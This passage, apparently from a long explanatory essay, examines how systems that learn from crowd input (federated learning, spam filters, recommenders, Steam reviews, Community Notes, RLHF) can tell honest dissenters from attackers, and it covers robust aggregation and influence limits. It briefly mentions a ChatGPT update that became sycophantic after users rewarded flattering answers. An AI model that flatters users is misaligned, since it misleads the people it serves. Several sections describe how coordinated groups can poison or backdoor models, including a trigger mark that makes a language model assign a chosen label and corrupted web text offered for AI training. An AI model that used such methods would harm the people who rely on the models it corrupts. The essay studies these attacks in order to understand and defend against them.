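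In general, the unavoidable error is at least a constant times δζ²/μ. Here δ (delta) is the share of participants who may be saboteurs, ζ² (zeta squared) is an upper limit on how much honest participants' updates vary, and μ (mu) measures how steeply the error rises away from the best setting. In the example, δ is 0.1, ζ² is 10 and μ is 1, so δζ²/μ is 1 and the error of 0.125 is an eighth of that. Longer training doesn't reduce this error. It disappears if all honest participants have the same data, because ζ² is then zero, so the bound results from differences among honest participants.

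Karimireddy and colleagues also measured how common defences affect unusual participants. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits and combined the participants' updates in five ways. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. Two other rules take a kind of median, and centred clipping limits how far any one update can pull the result. The table gives the share of test digits the model classified correctly.

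| Rule for combining updates | Some digits rare, no attackers | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each number | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The first test had 20 participants, all honest, but each had different digits and some digits were much rarer than others. The plain average worked well. Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits, because they treated honest participants with rare digits as if they were saboteurs. When every participant had a similar mix of digits, the same three rules scored about 98%.

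In the mimic attack, five of 25 participants copy the updates of one honest participant. The server can't tell the copies from the original, and each copy is a truthful report of the honest participant's data. The damage comes from counting that data six times. When all participants had similar data, the attack gained almost nothing over the plain average, because no participant had unusual data to exaggerate.

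Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing. The server averages random pairs of updates and applies the usual rule to the averages, so that an unusual update blends with an ordinary one before the rule can reject it. This helps, as the last column shows, but a single saboteur can spoil a whole pair, which in the worst case doubles the saboteurs' share. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing can't guarantee to reduce variety, because a random draw may leave the updates as different as before. Its own method, NNM, estimated the honest average more accurately in the paper's test.

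A model large enough to fit everyone's data at once can get around the lower bound, because honest participants agree more and more as training goes on, and a saboteur who keeps pushing the model in another direction stands out. A model with a single number can't fit both 0 and 10, but one that takes the phone's identity as an input can. A spam filter that takes each user's preferences into account avoids the conflict over gray mail in the same way. This works for differences in taste, but not for questions that need one shared answer, such as whether a bank's website is genuine.

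### Whose labels a quality filter removes

The digit experiment measured which data a defence ignores when nobody is attacking. Few of the tests described so far do the same for people, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis break down false positives by type of Telegram channel.

A filter can penalize dissent more heavily than carelessness. In a small example, ten people label 100 comments as acceptable or abusive. They agree on 80 of them, except that one careless person mislabels five. The other 20 comments contain a word that two people find abusive and eight, including the careless one, find harmless. Under the simpler penalty rule of Jagabathula and colleagues, people who give a disputed comment the same label split one penalty point equally. The two dissenters end up with 10.6 points each, the careless person with 7.5 and the other seven with 3.1 each.

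An operator who removes the two highest scorers therefore removes both dissenters and keeps the careless person. Agreement on the 20 disputed comments then rises to 100%. The cleaned data look better by the usual measure, but they no longer contain any objection to the word for a model to learn from. If the two dissenters belong to the group that the word insults, the operator has removed the people who know most about it.

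Asking people to label some comments a second time would separate careless answers from deliberate ones, but it would not distinguish dissenters from attackers. A careless person would probably not repeat the same mistakes, while dissenters would give the same answers again, and so would attackers who follow a plan.

### Sincere people with a plan

Some honest dissenters also organise, which removes the remaining difference between their records and an attacker's. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes *algorithmic collective action* as coordinated behaviour by users who want to steer a machine learning model towards a shared goal. In one form, the data strike, users withhold their data and send nothing false. Other collectives change the data they send.

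Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) give the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. They were motivated partly by the position of gig workers, who depend on platforms that rank and classify them. In one strategy, each member of the collective adds an inconspicuous mark to their own data and gives that data a label the group has chosen. The platform's model learns to associate the mark with the label, and afterwards anyone who adds the mark gets the label.

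Members only have to outweigh the ordinary data that already contains the mark. If the collective is a share α of all users and the mark occurs in a share ξ (xi) of ordinary data, an ideal classifier gives the chosen label to at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

of the data to which somebody later adds the mark. With a mark that occurs in one ordinary résumé in 100,000, a collective of 0.1% succeeds at least 99% of the time. If one résumé in 2,000 already contains it, the guarantee falls to about 50%.

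Hardt and colleagues tested whether an organised group could make a language model give a chosen label to résumés carrying the group's mark. The model had to tag almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés with ten computing skills. When members both added the mark and changed the label, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for almost perfect success. The group needed a few hundred when only members who already had the chosen label added the mark. Randomising some of the other users' labels made the task easier, so noise from honest users helps an organised group.

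This is technically a backdoor, with the mark as its trigger, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the connection. But they call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the members legitimately pursue interests that differ from the firm's. That description fits some of their examples better than others. A collective could use related methods to make a model ignore private information about its members. But freelancers who claim a skill they lack harm both the platform and their clients, who are not powerful firms.

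The case for collective action is stronger in music. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, imagine fans who want to help a little-known artist by each adding one agreed song to a playlist and changing nothing else. Small groups do best by placing it straight after the rarest song in the playlist, because the recommender has few other examples of what follows that song and each one has a large effect. Larger groups can do better by placing it just before a popular song.

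The researchers trained a version of the recommender used by the streaming service Deezer on about a million Spotify playlists. When fans controlled 0.02% of the playlists, about 200, the recommender suggested their song for about 0.46% of the test playlists, or 23 times the song's share of the training data. Putting the song in a random position in that many playlists had no effect. The fans need to know which songs are rare, but public play counts on Spotify's website were a good substitute for the real statistics.

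The campaign did little harm to other listeners. Even when it included more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the recommendations for the song replaced one that the listener would have wanted. The losses were spread over songs of all levels of popularity rather than falling on a single competing song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with attacks that use fake profiles, which often do considerable damage.

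They also admit that one person with many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use the same method. The recommender receives the same data whether 200 fans each change one playlist or one promoter changes 200 playlists that look equally genuine. Whether the campaign is fair depends on who is behind it, and the playlists don't record that.

### Review bombs on Steam

Valve, which runs the computer game shop Steam, had to turn this kind of distinction into a rule. A *review bomb* is a sudden mass of reviews meant to lower a product's score, like the campaign against CNN's app. In March 2019, Valve decided to leave off-topic review bombs out of its scores, according to Game Developer's *Steam user reviews will no longer count 'off-topic review bombs'* (2019). One recent case at the time involved the Taiwanese horror game *Devotion*, which contained an insult to China's president,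 according to GamesBeat's *Valve plans to mitigate ‘off-topic review bombs’ on Steam*.

Valve's rule asks whether the reviews are relevant and ignores whether they are sincere. Its full statement is in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. A review bomb is off-topic if it concerns something that Valve considers unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. The procedure has four steps:

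1. Software looks for unusual review activity on every game, without trying to explain it.
2. Valve's staff investigate the cause.
3. If they find an off-topic review bomb, they mark its start and end and tell the developer.
4. Steam leaves every review from that period out of the game's score.

The reviews stay on the site, and users can choose to see scores that include them. Valve ran the software over Steam's whole history and found that off-topic review bombs caused only a small part of the unusual activity. Valve said it dealt with 44 of these review bombs in 2019 (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year*, 2020).

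Valve openly acknowledges that the fourth step also discards honest reviews. It could not read every review, so it excludes even sincere reviews of the game itself if they appear during the affected week. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, and then gets 3,000 hostile reviews and 200 ordinary ones in a week. Counting them all lowers the score to about 70%. Leaving out the week restores it to 90% but discards the 200 ordinary reviews, which is a small loss unless those reviewers had discovered a new fault.

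After long debates, Valve classed complaints about copy protection and licence terms as off-topic, because the "general" player cares less about them. A player who won't buy games with intrusive copy protection is clearly an honest dissenter, but the rule discounts that player's vote when enough others share the view at the same time.

Valve's current guide for developers, Steamworks' *User Reviews*, is hard to reconcile with this. It says that reviews about a game's business practices are valid feedback, yet it excludes review bombs unrelated to the product or service from the score. A single review that moderators find off-topic becomes less visible but still counts towards the score, while reviews in an off-topic bomb stay visible but don't count. So the same complaint can count when one person makes it but not when thousands do. The best defence of this rule is that a few odd reviews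 hardly change a score, while a sudden mass of them can make it useless for a while.

### Three ways to define an attack

These cases fall on different sides of the line depending on whether the operator defines an attack by deception, by intent or by harm.

| Case | Deception | Intent to change the system's output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertiser marks his own mail "not spam" from 50 accounts | About the mail and about who is voting | Yes | Spam reaches inboxes |
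| Freelancers add a hidden mark but keep their true labels | Only through the mark | Yes | Clients may get unsuitable candidates |
| Fans add one song to their own playlists | Slight, since its position doesn't reflect how they listen | Yes | Little in simulation |
| Players protest about a game's licence terms | None, if they mean it | Yes | The score may predict buyers' enjoyment less well |
| Poison Fountain offers corrupted text for AI training | Yes | Yes | Depends on what models learn from it |
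| ChatGPT users approve flattering answers | None | No | A more sycophantic model |

A definition based on deception protects dissent best. It lets people hold any opinion, organise and announce their campaign, as long as they don't invent accounts or report what they don't believe. An operator can also sometimes establish the relevant facts, such as whether 50 accounts belong to one person. Steam's ban on reviewing from several accounts or for payment largely follows this definition. But the definition doesn't cover the senders in Barreno and colleagues' dictionary attack, whose spam was correctly labelled and still ruined the filter.

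Intent is useful because it helps predict what people will do next. Someone who wants the filter to fail will look for a way around each new defence, while a collector who likes watch adverts will go on clicking as before. Intent also distinguishes sabotage from an accident that causes the same damage. As De Toni and colleagues note, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risk of intentional manipulation. But intent is invisible, and it also covers too much, since every fan who promotes a song and every protester who leaves a bad review intends to change the outcome. De Toni and colleagues even use "collective" and "adversaries" interchangeably. That is reasonable in a study of how much a group can change a system, but it doesn't help decide whether the group should be allowed to.

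An operator who looks only at harm doesn't have to determine intent. People who use a filter care whether it works, and the sycophantic update did damage although its users were sincere. Valve's test of relevance is a version of this approach. But the operator usually decides what counts as harm, and a platform may consider a union of underpaid freelancers harmful even if the union is in the right. Harm can also be hard to show. Steamworks reports no correlation between review bombs and purchases, although it warns that the bombs can be hard on the developers' staff.

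Whether an operator needs evidence of harm or of deception should depend on what the operator plans to do. Harm is enough reason to leave input out of a score or a training set, because excluding it doesn't accuse anyone. Suspending an account punishes its owner, so the operator should have evidence of deception.

Poison Fountain is hard to classify only if sincere belief in a cause excuses false input. The people who supply its text may honestly believe that AI companies should not train on the web, but the text is still corrupted, and a model can learn only the errors from it, not the supporters' opinion. A person who refuses to share data, or who gives a chatbot's answers a thumbs-down in protest, is much closer to an honest dissenter.

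### Evidence from outside the ratings

Attackers can copy the pattern of honest ratings, so an operator needs other information and can start by asking users for their reasons. A collector can explain why he wants watch adverts, and Valve's staff read reviews and discussions to find out what caused a surge. Reasons can also reveal something the majority has missed, such as an insult that most labellers didn't recognise. They have become easy to fake, because a language model can write 50 different explanations in a minute, but they are more useful when they include something the operator can check. Steam displays how long each reviewer has played and counts only reviews from accounts that bought the game on Steam. An attacker who wants 200 votes on a $20 game would then have to spend $4,000.

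Votes on unrelated items can show whether an opinion is part of a wider taste. Suppose 70% of watch collectors who want watch adverts also want jewellery adverts. One account that wants watch adverts but rejects jewellery adverts is weak evidence of an attack, since 30% of genuine collectors do the same. But about 35 of 50 independent collectors should want both, so if all 50 accounts reject jewellery adverts, they are almost certainly not a sample of collectors. To pass this check, an attacker has to copy the full voting records of real collectors, which requires access to those records and many extra votes that help the operator. Hijacked accounts and the playlists of real fans already have a real history without copying.

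Honest dissenters also differ from attackers in how they react when the facts change. If a developer repairs a fault, many of those who complained about it should change their reviews, and Steam may prompt people who left a bad review but kept playing to reconsider it. Accounts that follow a plan have no reason to respond. This test works only if the new fact bears on the stated objection. Repairing a crash won't satisfy someone who objects to the copy protection, and a person of firm principles may not change their mind about anything. An attacker can imitate honest users by having some accounts change their reviews, but this loses votes. If 40 of 200 hostile accounts switch sides after the repair, the campaign's lead shrinks by 40%, from 200 votes to 120.

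It also makes sense to investigate users who stand to gain from what the system learns, but their gain is weak evidence of an attack. A rival shopkeeper profits when customers stop receiving a competitor's mail, but the people with the most to gain are often those with the best reason to speak, such as freelancers whom a platform ranks unfairly or customers whom a seller has cheated. An attacker can also hide their gain by working through an agency, though this means paying a fee and risking that somebody talks.

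Hidden common control is the strongest evidence of the five, because a dissenter has little reason to pose as 50 people. Signs of it include shared payment details, accounts that pass names among themselves and identical timing. A single sign can still mislead, since students in one dormitory may share a network address. How far to trust a sign also depends on how common attackers are among the users. Concealment matters as much as control because groups also coordinate openly, as in the public thread that started the campaign against CNN's app or a union's call to its members.

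An attacker can avoid common control by paying real people to act. De Toni and colleagues cite prices of $0.80 to $3.00 for 100 real users who will interact with a chosen profile. At those rates, 2,000 people would cost $16 to $60, although written reviews presumably cost more. Each person has their own device and history, and perhaps their own wording. A payment connects them, but the agency that hired them usually holds the record of it, where the operator can't see it.

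## Limiting influence without identifying attackers

An operator who can't see the agency's payment records can still reduce the hired accounts' influence by limiting how much any one account can change the result. Identifying the hostile accounts then matters less. *Robust aggregation* means combining inputs so that a limited number of hostile ones can shift the result only by a bounded amount.

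### Means, trimmed means and medians

Suppose nine customers report how many days a shop took to deliver their orders: 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A rival then opens several accounts that each report 60 days. The operator could publish the mean of all the reports, the median (the middle report when all are in order), or a *trimmed mean*, which leaves out the highest and lowest few reports (here two at each end).

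| Fake reports of 60 days | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 24.0 | 21.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 60 |

The rival can move the mean as far as they like with one extreme report. A claim of 6,000 days, for example, would raise it to about 604. The trimmed mean discards the two highest reports, so it excludes extreme claims from two fake accounts but would include one from a third. The median stays between 2 and 6 days, whatever number the rival chooses, as long as honest customers outnumber the fake ones.

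For yes-or-no votes, the median is the same as the majority vote, so it gives no extra protection. In the poll about the watch advert, 200 fake accounts would still force a tie.

Taking the median also disregards honest people whose experience is unusual. If six mainland customers wait 3 days and four islanders wait 12, the median is 3, and it would stay 3 however much longer the islanders waited. For much the same reason, models trained with medians in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests failed to learn the rare digits.

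### The influence limiter

A median gives an account with years of useful ratings no more say than one opened this morning. A reputation score does distinguish between them, but an account can earn a high one and then lie at almost full weight. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method that lets an account do only about as much harm as it has already done good. They introduced this *influence limiter* in 2007. For each user who receives recommendations (the target), it works as follows:

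1. When someone rates an item, record how much the rating changes the prediction for the target.
2. When the target later rates the same item, work out whether that change made the prediction better or worse.
3. Add any improvement to the rater's credit, or subtract any harm.
4. On the next item, scale down the rater's influence so that the worst possible harm is no greater than the credit.

Every account starts with a credit of *c*/*n*, where *c* is the total damage the operator will accept and *n* is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand.

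Suppose *c* is 10 and *n* is 1,000, so a new account has a credit of 0.01. The recommender gives the target a 50% chance of liking a film, and the new account's top rating would normally raise that to 90%. If the target then disliked the film, the gap between prediction and outcome would grow by 0.4. Because the account has only 0.01 of credit, the limiter lets it raise the prediction only to 51%. If the target likes the film, the gap shrinks by 0.01 and the account's credit doubles to 0.02. If the target dislikes it, the account loses its 0.01 of credit.

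Resnick and Sami call a system (*n*, *c*)-robust if an attacker with up to *n* fake accounts can't cause more than *c* in total immediate damage across all items. The limiter meets this standard under mild technical assumptions and needs no minimum share of honest raters. An attacker can still earn credit with accurate ratings and use it to mislead the system, but the net damage from each account never exceeds *c*/*n*. Copying other people's accurate ratings earns little credit, because a rating gets credit only for changing the prediction.

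This protection also reduces the influence of honest raters. Even an account that is always right can at most double its credit with each film in the example, so its first six ratings count for less than they should. If the operator wanted the same limit on damage from a million fake accounts, new accounts would start with 0.00001, and the limiter would hold back the first 16 ratings. The loss grows slowly because each doubling of *n* holds back only about one more rating from each honest rater. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information the limiter discards from each honest rater, across all the items that person rates, is at most of order log(*n*/*c*).

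In 2008 they proved that no other method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. A system needs many ratings to tell a well-informed newcomer from a lucky guesser, and until then it has to restrict both. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything honest raters contribute.

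The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. A false rating may also distort the recommender's estimates of how similar films or users are, which can make later predictions worse. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat because recommenders often use well-known methods, so an attacker can calculate the later effects in advance.

Even without a limiter, people who rate many products are harder to mislead. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) studies linear recommenders that predict a user's taste from other people's ratings. If manipulators supply a share *r* of the data and the user has already rated *m* products, the distortion, by the paper's measure, is at most

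(1/*m*) × ln(1/(1 − *r*)).

When half the data are false, the limit is 0.69 for a user who has rated one product and 0.035 for one who has rated 20. Each new rating makes it clearer whether the user resembles the real raters or the invented ones, so the false data have less influence. The limit holds even if the manipulators coordinate.

### Learning who should deal with whom

The influence limiter decides how far each rater may affect a prediction. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) instead describes a system that learns which pairs of users should interact. The model has *N* users and *T* rounds. In each round, two users have a chance to interact, for example by trading, and do so only if both agree. Each can gain or lose at most ρ (rho) and learns only their own result.

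Let *H* be any group of honest users who follow the protocol. Christiano compares their total payoff with what they would have got by always dealing with one another and never with outsiders. His protocol guarantees that, on average, they fall short of this by at most a constant times

ρ(*NT*²)^(1/3).

If there are *k* rounds per user, so that *T* = *kN*, this equals ρ*N* × *k*^(2/3). Each additional dishonest user therefore adds at most about ρ*k*^(2/3) to the honest users' combined loss, which grows more slowly than *k*. Leaving out the constant, the added loss per round is 0.1ρ when *k* is 1,000 and 0.01ρ when *k* is a million.

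The protocol doesn't need to know who belongs to *H*, and the guarantee holds for every honest group at once. Collectors who want watch adverts can be one such group, and people who hate those adverts another. If each group's votes only make the other's results worse, the protocol must let each group do nearly as well as it would with the other excluded. Attackers who copy the pattern of honest votes can defeat any rule that has to pick one group for everybody, but this protocol can use each user's own results to tell which group suits that user.

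A central planner runs the protocol using a table of probabilities, one for each pair of users, all starting at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses how strongly to "cut" or "join" each pair. A cut of 0.25 lowers a probability of 0.8 to 0.6, while a join of 0.5 closes half the gap to 1 and raises 0.8 to 0.9. If some honest group were doing much worse than it could on its own, joining its members and cutting them off from outsiders would improve the results. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind, so no honest group can do much worse than it could on its own for long.

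Christiano's main example is a community whose members do one another favours. A favour costs Alice 1 and brings Bob 1 + ε on average, but by chance Bob gets either ρ or nothing. When Bob reports nothing, he may have been unlucky, Alice may have only claimed to help, or Bob may be lying. The protocol doesn't have to establish which. If a share α of the users is honest, each of them gains on average at least

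αε*k* − (a constant) × ρ*k*^(2/3)/α.

If half the users are honest, ε = 0.5, ρ = 2 and the constant is 1, the guarantee becomes positive only after about 4,100 rounds per user. It is therefore more useful for a busy marketplace than for a site where people rarely trade.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Christiano proves that under any protocol, honest users in some situations lose at least order ρ√(*NT*), which is ρ√*k* for each dishonest user. They lose this much just gathering enough evidence to identify the dishonest users statistically, because chance alone moves a total of *k* results by about √*k*. For *k* = 10,000 and ρ = 1, ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 100 per dishonest user and the protocol's guarantee is about 460.

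The guarantee also requires either that users can pay each other, that only one side of each interaction has anything at stake (as when a viewer picks a film), or that the two sides expect to gain equally. Accounts need verifiable identities as well. The protocol evaluates interactions that somebody else proposes, so it can warn a buyer about a merchant but can't pick the best of a hundred merchants who sell the same item.

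*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) extends the idea to users who share what they learn about sources of predictions, or "experts". The experts might be a million possible settings of a spam filter. Each time a user gets a message, they choose one setting, see how well every setting would have done, and may post the results on a public board, where dishonest users can post anything.

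Christiano's algorithm has each expert learn which users it should advise. A setting that works well for watch collectors gains weight by advising collectors and loses weight by advising people who don't want its advice, so it learns to leave them alone. If honest users make up a share α below one half, each of them loses at most about

√(*k* × (ln *M*/|*H*| + ln(1/α)))

over *k* decisions, compared with using the best setting for the group from the start. Here *M* is the number of settings and |*H*| is the number of honest users.

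Suppose *M* is a million, each user makes 100 decisions, and 1,000 of 10,000 users are honest. Ignoring constant factors, a user learning alone would lose about 37, and honest users who knew and trusted one another would lose about 1.2 each. The algorithm guarantees a loss of at most about 15. This is still better than learning alone, even though 90% of the users may be lying, but nearly all of that loss comes from having to find out whom to believe.

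### Community Notes

Some systems have to give everybody the same answer. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, attaches a note to a misleading post for all readers or for none. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). The algorithm favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its formula for the expected rating of note *n* by rater *u*:

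μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ (mu) is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's bias *f*ᵤ by the note's bias *f*ₙ, so it is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. Users don't report their politics. The algorithm chooses all these values together to fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for extreme values. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its bias is between −0.5 and 0.5.

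Suppose 80 raters have a bias of 1 and 20 have a bias of −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.3. The larger group rates one note 1 and the smaller group rates it 0, for an average of 0.8. The formula fits these ratings exactly with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a bias of 0.5, so the note stays hidden. Both groups give a second note 0.75 on average. The formula gives that note a helpfulness of 0.45 and no bias, so X publishes it despite its lower average.

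A partisan group that votes as a bloc on everything achieves little, because the algorithm attributes its votes to bias. To have more influence, a coordinated group has to look neutral or pose as people from both sides. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that new accounts have an advantage in this. The penalty on extreme values keeps a new rater's estimated bias near zero until enough ratings accumulate, so the algorithm treats the newcomer as neutral. It gives every rater equal weight after adjusting for leniency and bias.

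If the other estimates stay fixed, a note's helpfulness is roughly its average rating after subtracting μ, leniency and bias from each rating. For the second note, the 100 honest raters contribute 0.45 each on average. A neutral-looking account that rates the note 0 contributes −0.3. Eight such accounts lower the average to (45 − 2.4)/108, or 0.394, and the note disappears.

X's algorithm also has a filter that removes raters whose votes regularly conflict with the final decisions. Truong and colleagues tested the complete open-source program on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings. Some raters voted honestly except on notes they thought were helpful enough to publish, which they rated as unhelpful. The filter removed most of these saboteurs when they were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and did this consistently, they had shifted the consensus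 with which the filter compared their votes, and the program withheld every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones.

These saboteurs all pushed in the same direction, though they had no common plan. Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who coordinated against helpful notes of one political leaning, and report that a minority of 5 to 20% can suppress the notes it targets. The exact threshold of 12% is somewhat uncertain because it comes from one simulated dataset for each combination of settings.

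The program also made many mistakes without any saboteurs. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it withheld more than 40% of them under all the conditions tested, and over 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. According to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, the real site, X, had published only 8.3% of all notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Most people have seen a post by then, so an attacker who only wants a correction to come too late may not have to do anything.

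Goyal and colleagues propose giving raters unequal weight. They multiply the note's helpfulness in the formula by each rater's *quality sensitivity*, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the estimated helpfulness of notes after accounting for leniency and bias. If the eight accounts in the example had a sensitivity of 0.1 and the honest raters had 1, the note's helpfulness would fall from 0.45 to about 0.447, and X would still publish it.

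The researchers tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, the new formula matched the present one's accuracy with 26 to 40% fewer ratings, so notes could appear sooner. When they added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less. In fully simulated data, the AUC for telling good raters from bad was above 0.94.

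However, quality sensitivity depends on an account's past ratings, so an attacker can earn high sensitivity by rating ordinary notes honestly and save its false ratings for the note it wants to remove. The formula also measures raters against its own estimates of helpfulness. If there are enough saboteurs to shift those estimates, as there were in Truong and colleagues' simulation, they may earn high sensitivity too.

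There is little evidence of real manipulation. In *Hijacking Community Notes*, Kahn (2025) reports on 2,018 posts that promoted material from the Pravda network. Of these, 156 had notes. 12% of the notes supported the network's claims, and 58% of those, or about 11 notes, showed signs of coordination or deception, such as identical wording. Kahn's employer sells tools for detecting such campaigns. He also describes an influential user who told followers to vote down a note on his own post. The followers may well have agreed with him, which would make them organised dissenters.

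### Removing the reward for lying

Raters may also misreport their preferences to get a result they like better. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training language models on people's choices between answers.

In an example adapted from their paper, Anna cares only about how friendly an answer is, and Ben only about how accurate it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities. Answer B scores 0.75 for friendliness and 0 for accuracy. If both report honestly and the developer adds up their satisfaction, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if Anna pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes friendliness, the two opinions on accuracy cancel out, so only friendliness counts and B wins. Anna's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from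 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in bad cases a single strategic labeller (a person who compares answers) can make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Their alternative uses medians:

1. From each labeller's choices, estimate how much weight that person gives to each quality.
2. Put a margin of uncertainty around each estimate.
3. For each quality, take the median weight across labellers, which gives a range of possible medians.
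4. Train the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable values in that range.

If a third labeller, Carla, agrees with Ben, the honest weights for accuracy are 0, 1 and 1, and the median is 1. Anna can report −1 or −100 and the median stays at 1. But the honest weights for friendliness are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and Anna's sincere preference has no effect on the model.

The method is only approximately strategyproof. A labeller's gain from lying is at most of order κ√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of qualities, *n* is now the number of comparisons that each labeller makes, and κ (kappa) is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. The loss of quality, compared with the model that would satisfy the labellers best on average, is at most of order

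√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

for *k* labellers, leaving out logarithms and a factor for coverage. The first part arises because a median differs from an average, and it shrinks as labellers join. The second comes from uncertainty about each labeller and grows with their number. To make it as small as the first, each labeller has to make about *k*³ comparisons, or a million for a group of 100. This is an upper limit and real losses may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

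The guarantees depend on a strong assumption, roughly that the developer can adjust each quality of the model independently of the others. Detail and brevity clearly violate it, since increasing one reduces the other. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of labellers. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, according to which such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

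Strategyproofness also considers only one liar at a time. It means that no single person can gain by changing their report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. It doesn't rule out manipulation by a group. If 60 accounts out of 100 all reported a dislike of accuracy, they would control the median. The method does remove an honest person's temptation to exaggerate, which should make the remaining data more truthful.

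*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents Licchavi, a method that limits each user's influence in a system that trains one shared model and a personal model for every user. With the delivery times, the mean is the point where the reports balance if each pulls harder the farther away it is, so a report of 6,000 days pulls very hard. The median is the point where they balance if every report pulls equally hard. Licchavi works almost like the median. Each user can pull the shared model in any one direction with at most a fixed force, and users who have supplied little data pull more weakly.

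Farhadkhani and colleagues prefer limiting influence to deleting outliers, because deletion may silence a minority in a political dispute. Under their method, Licchavi, an extreme opinion still has influence, but making it more extreme does not increase that influence. They prove that the method is strategyproof only under a restrictive condition on the data, and approximately strategyproof when there are very many users.

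A developer can also use charges to discourage false reports. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask labellers to report how strongly they favour each answer, as a set of probabilities, and design charges that make the truthful report the best choice. Few people would keep rating answers if they could be charged for it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical.

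### What newcomers and dissenters pay

Many honest people use a site only briefly. In the influence limiter example, a visitor who rates three films perfectly can move the third prediction by only 0.04 instead of 0.4. If most visitors leave after three ratings, the system wastes most of the information in their ratings. Community Notes instead counts new raters in full, which helps both honest newcomers and new fake accounts.

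An operator can give newcomers more influence by making accounts harder to obtain. Any limit per account already requires this. Suppose the operator checks registrations and concludes that nobody can control more than 20 accounts. With *c* still at 10, each newcomer starts with a credit of 0.5 instead of 0.01 and has full influence on the first film.

Dissenters lose most when a system gives everyone the same answer. The median doesn't reflect Anna's wish for friendliness, and X keeps a true note hidden if only one side finds it helpful. Community Notes also models disagreement along a single dimension, so people who dissent for some other reason, such as a specialist who knows that a popular note misreads a study, may look like careless raters.

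Methods that give different users different results treat dissenters better. The influence limiter scores raters against the target user's own later ratings, so a collector's recommendations can depend mainly on other collectors. Christiano's protocols let whole groups coexist, but the burden is heavier for small groups. By the formula for shared predictions, the burden of finding like-minded users is about 2.6 times as high for someone whose group makes up 1% of users as for someone whose group makes up half. De Toni and colleagues' personal cut-offs avoid this burden, but users lose the benefit of learning from others.

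### When limits make detection unnecessary

Resnick and Sami argue that attackers have no reason to attack once the possible damage is small enough. How small depends on the number of people affected. The limiter bounds the damage to one target, or to a group of users who all get the same recommendations. A *c* of 10 allows the equivalent of ten completely wrong predictions for each target. One viewer will hardly notice ten bad films among hundreds, but a promoter who reaches a million viewers may still make a profit, so the operator of a large site should choose a much smaller *c*.

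Limits on influence work best where the truth is known soon afterwards and no single mistake does much harm, as with film recommendations and most small purchases. The operator of such a system can cap each account's influence and check that accounts aren't free, without working out who is lying.

The focused attack on SpamBayes, by contrast, makes the user lose a single message. Any practical limit on average error would allow that loss, and later ratings might never reveal it. Limits would not have prevented the sycophantic version of ChatGPT either, because a method that rewards raters for predicting what users will like would have given the votes for flattery more influence.

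With web text, a rule limiting each website to one document per subject would stop an attacker with one site, but not one who spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 sites, unless the developer found out that the sites had the same owner.

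## Acting on an uncertain suspicion

When limits on influence are not enough, the operator has to look for attackers. The search usually produces a list of suspects, some of whom are innocent.

### How many flags are right

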